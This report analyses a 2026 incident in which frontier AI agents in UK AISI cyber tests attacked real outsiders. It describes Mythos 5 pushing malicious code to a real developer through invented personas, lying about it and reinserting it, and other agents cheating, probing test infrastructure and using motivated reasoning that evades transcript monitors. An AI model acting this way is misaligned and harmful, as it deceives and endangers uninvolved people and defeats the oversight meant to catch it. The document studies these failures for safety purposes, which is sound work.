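Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents taking one of AISI's cyber tests tried to deceive and attack real people on the open internet. AISI meant to measure the models' capabilities and accidentally learned how some of them were inclined to behave. The episode shows how an institute long experienced in testing for misuse handled misalignment it found during that work.

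### Cheating and an early alert

On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating that its cyber testers had repeatedly encountered. The paper defines cheating as reaching a goal by a route that is outside the task or against its rules. A hacking test needs such a definition because the model is supposed to break into some systems but not others.

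AISI had another AI model read the records of its cyber tests and flag any cheating. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, and probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than weaker ones, so AISI thought that a developer's training methods strongly influenced how often its models cheated. The true rates may be higher than reported, because the model flagging the cheating can miss cases.

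When asked about the cheating, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

One episode in the study looks more serious in hindsight. A setup mistake left one test with no solution. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into UK AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that it could have worked against less secure systems. AISI responded by strengthening its defenses. This did not protect other people on the internet, though as far as AISI knew at that point, no model had attacked them during an AISI test.

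### Ten runs out of 122

In the July test, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on the two ranges a total of 122 times. The table combines the counts in AISI's August incident report with Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
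| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. It then concluded that the target network got some of its software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project there whose developer had no connection to the test. It submitted a malicious change to the project and invented several people to press the developer to accept it. When an outsider warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent called it an honest mistake, appeared to fix it, and tried to put the malicious part back.

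The developer never accepted the change. A member of the public had opened the code in an isolated environment built for handling dangerous software. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it conceded that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on somebody being careful.

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally prone to this, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for nine or more of the ten affected runs would have been less than 2 percent. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they were not entirely so. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One bad run may therefore have made another more likely.

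AISI had also accidentally made some of the runs unsolvable, as it had in the earlier episode. The instructions prohibited the agent from using the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 received these instructions in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven. An impossible task may push a model towards desperate methods, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents acted outside the test even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

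### Trap, lapse or outdated practice

AISI routinely gave agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because a criminal would have it. A model tested without it would look less dangerous than it is. AISI also left out the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking, because they would have hidden some of what the models could do. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Its security team watched for unusual traffic across its systems, but nobody had built a monitor to follow this kind of test as it ran.

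This trade-off was sensible with older models, because a model that can't get through a weakly defended practice network is unlikely to do much harm to outsiders. AISI noted that other testers commonly used the same settings. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but said "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced."

The practice was out of date by 25 July at the latest. In April a model had completed one of AISI's simulated company networks for the first time. On 21 July, the day of the cheating study, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later Anthropic paused all its cyber evaluations, according to the news site Forkast. AISI may not have known why, since Anthropic did not report until 30 July that Claude models had got into real computer systems during tests. But AISI already had its own example of a model attacking something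 it shouldn't have after being given an unsolvable task and an internet connection. The day after AISI disclosed the incident, the software developer Willison (2026) began an account of it with "It happened again" and said AISI had accidentally attacked other companies while testing models with their safety filters off.

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have applied them to cyber tests without learning anything new. That part of the failure is better described as a lapse than as a competency trap, which in the strict sense requires an organization to lack practice with the better routine.

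Live monitoring is a closer fit. AISI had built an automated monitor to read transcripts, but used it after the tests were over, to find out how often models had cheated. In April AISI had planned to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its simulated networks, to make them harder for models to attack. So its cyber specialists planned how a simulated company would monitor a model before they planned how to monitor their own tests. Levinthal and March would expect a specialized organization to develop this way.

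The way success was measured also contributed. The test was meant to estimate what a model could do, and open internet access improved that estimate. Nobody was scoring the test on its risk to outsiders. Judged only on the quality of its estimates, the routine worked well until the morning of 28 July.

### The first response

The security team's general monitoring raised the alarm when it picked up data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testers began reading the agent's records within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the conduct had begun on 25 July, and the alarm depended on the agent choosing an unusual route. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes results, so it would probably have found the malicious code eventually, but somebody might have installed it by then.

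AISI cut off its staff's access to the most capable models, told GitHub and the others affected, and published its account a week later. It promised tighter network controls, monitoring that could block actions during a test, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had by then scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar conduct it might have missed. Anthropic wrote in October that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

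At first, Anthropic, the model's developer, treated events like this mainly as failures of the testing arrangements. In July it called the most serious of its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, according to Forkast. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that its own incidents happened because an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, while in AISI's case the access was deliberate. In its first statement on AISI's case, reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By October, however, it was describing the use of fake identities as "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI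 Test* (2026).

Both descriptions can be right, and they lead to different fixes. A better sandbox would have protected the developer on GitHub whatever the model was inclined to do, but it would not protect a company that gives the same model internet access because its job requires it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding an alignment investigation to the security work.

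### Replaying the attack

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. AISI first asked why Mythos 5 had referred in the transcripts to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, the main fault would lie in the model's understanding of the situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this possibility by replaying the attack with different information.

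Long tasks produce more text than a model can keep in view, so the software periodically has it write a summary of its progress and continue from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet was the real one. Then they did one of two things:

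- They let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. Another AI model, with no internet connection, invented the result of each action.
- They asked the model directly about the developer and about what the test allowed.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it carried on with the task instead, it kept attacking in every trial the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. An honest mistake would have become less common as the evidence built up, but only the model's answers changed in that way.

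The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the model's notes. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. Developers would normally put such an instruction in the original task, where a model might take it more seriously than in its own notes. The result is also encouraging, because the other 22 runs stopped. Information about the victim had made no visible difference, but a plain prohibition usually worked, and AISI had not given one in July.

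Other models had the same gap between what they said and what they did. Of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

### Reasons that all point one way

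Mythos 5 gave many bad reasons for thinking its target was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the developer must be an AI agent planted for the exercise. A human programmer who uses an AI assistant would have the same file, so the file does not favor either explanation.

The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each model used them when asked if the developer was real. Mythos 5 used them most often, even compared with less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably just to finish the task.

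That is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nearly everything in a cyber range is simulated, so a model has some reason to assume that its targets are too, and it would then tend to mistake real things for simulated ones even without a motive. This explains the replays less well, since the model attacked even when it could identify the person as real. The investigators also had no details of how Anthropic had trained the model, and they relied heavily on its written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its behavior.

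In many of the attacks, the models did not reason explicitly about harm to real people. Such reasoning appeared in 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model.

Bad reasoning like this is a problem for anyone who monitors models by reading their thoughts, because a monitor that relies on a model's account of its situation can miss cases where that account is wrong. Anthropic had found similarly biased reasoning in September, when it studied four incidents from its own testing. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in its incident, because the model's reasoning made the action look legitimate.

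### A hundred simulated challenges

To find out whether the July attack was a fluke, AISI built a new propensity test. Each of its 100 simulated scenarios gives a model a hacking challenge with a defined target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The test measures whether the model will attack an outsider, such as a programmer whose software the target might use. The table gives the results from Järviniemi and colleagues, with the cyber classifiers off.

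| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
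| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column makes some of the percentages less reassuring. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it thought an attack would be too difficult. It might do worse where attacking is easier, and so might a more capable model with the same inclinations. Opus 4.8's 8 percent may also be too low, because it often ran out of room before it could finish.

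These simulations can make a model look worse or better than it is. A model may attack because it decides its surroundings are fake and thinks nobody will be hurt. It may also recognize the test and behave well, which AISI worried about in its sabotage test.

Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that later Claude models were far less aggressive, but AISI and Anthropic interpret the newer models' low scores differently. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models knew they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, and later Claude models raised it much more often.

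Suppose Mythos 5.1 were as inclined to attack as Mythos 5, but always behaved when it recognized a test. For recognition alone to explain the drop from 60 percent to 0.3 percent, it would have to recognize 99.5 percent of the scenarios. That seems unlikely, although a mild suspicion could be enough to make a model careful. Better training probably did help, but these figures don't show how much. Anthropic, unlike AISI, knows what it changed in training, but it also has more to gain from crediting that training for the drop.

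The two accounts also appear to conflict on a smaller point. AISI wrote in August that no agent had tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's systems. Anthropic reviewed eight other runs and found that Mythos 5 had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of them. Both statements can be true if that computer was the agent's own machine inside the sandbox.

### Counting bad conduct in a simulation

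Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat a model's bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes its surroundings as a simulation. Before July, a tester who saw a model attack somebody while calling the target simulated might have dismissed the result, especially if the target really was simulated.

The incident is a good reason to follow the advice, because Mythos 5 used the same excuse, that its target was simulated, about a real person. If a model calls real targets simulated about as often as it does simulated ones, a tester learns nothing from the remark about what the model would do outside a test. Some models also make such remarks in ordinary use.

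The rule will produce some false alarms. A model that attacks only because it has correctly worked out that it is in a simulation would count as misaligned, even though it might never attack a real target. The rule is also one-sided, because good conduct by a model that recognizes a test still counts little in its favor. An institute that has to warn a government about danger is probably right to err this way, but the rule is less useful for ranking models or telling a developer whether its training has worked.

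GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, was an early case for the rule. UK AISI tested it in simulations of this kind before its public release, and *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported on 28 September that the model attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. But Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were made up, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 percent for the rest. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left Astra out of the replays, where they wanted to compare its words with its conduct. They kept it in the larger test because its attacks still broke the limits of its task.

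OpenAI's own alignment evaluations had been more favorable, finding Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The two findings do not have to conflict, because a model could behave better across a wide range of tasks and worse in long hacking challenges. A 9 September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

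### What cyber testing contributed

AISI found this misalignment because it was testing for misuse. The challenge was long and difficult, and the model had real tools and few restrictions. Those conditions would be hard to reproduce in a dedicated propensity test. AISI's sabotage test had found no model that started sabotage on its own, but that test covered different work and did not include Mythos 5. The cyber testers were also able to recognize a supply-chain attack.

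AISI already had people who could study it. Four of the six researchers who wrote up the October investigation had also written the sabotage study with Souly and others, and they used an adapted version of the same simulation tool. AISI tested Astra's inclinations within two months of the July alarm, whereas the NRC needed about two years after Three Mile Island to set up its first human-factors research branch. If skill in cyber testing had crowded out this other expertise, AISI would have had to start hiring in August.

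On the other hand, AISI employed alignment researchers and still ran a cyber test that was not designed to look for misaligned conduct. The cheating study shows that AISI staff knew models would break the rules. They had used that knowledge to make scores more accurate, but had not yet used it to change the conditions of the next test. An organization can build two kinds of expertise and still fail to connect them, as AISI did here.

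The new test also stays close to what AISI already does well. It checks for misalignment that shows up as unauthorized hacking, and Järviniemi and colleagues say their findings may not extend beyond cybersecurity challenges. A model that quietly did poor safety research would pass. The incident has therefore made AISI better at testing for the kind of misalignment closest to its earlier work, but it is too early to tell whether the harder kinds will get the same attention.

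An outside review could check AISI's account of its own mistakes, including how long it had known that open internet access was risky. In August AISI was still settling the scope of such a review with METR. In October it was sharing the transcripts with METR, which does not appear to have published its findings by early December. AISI notes that cheating had also significantly affected METR's own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.
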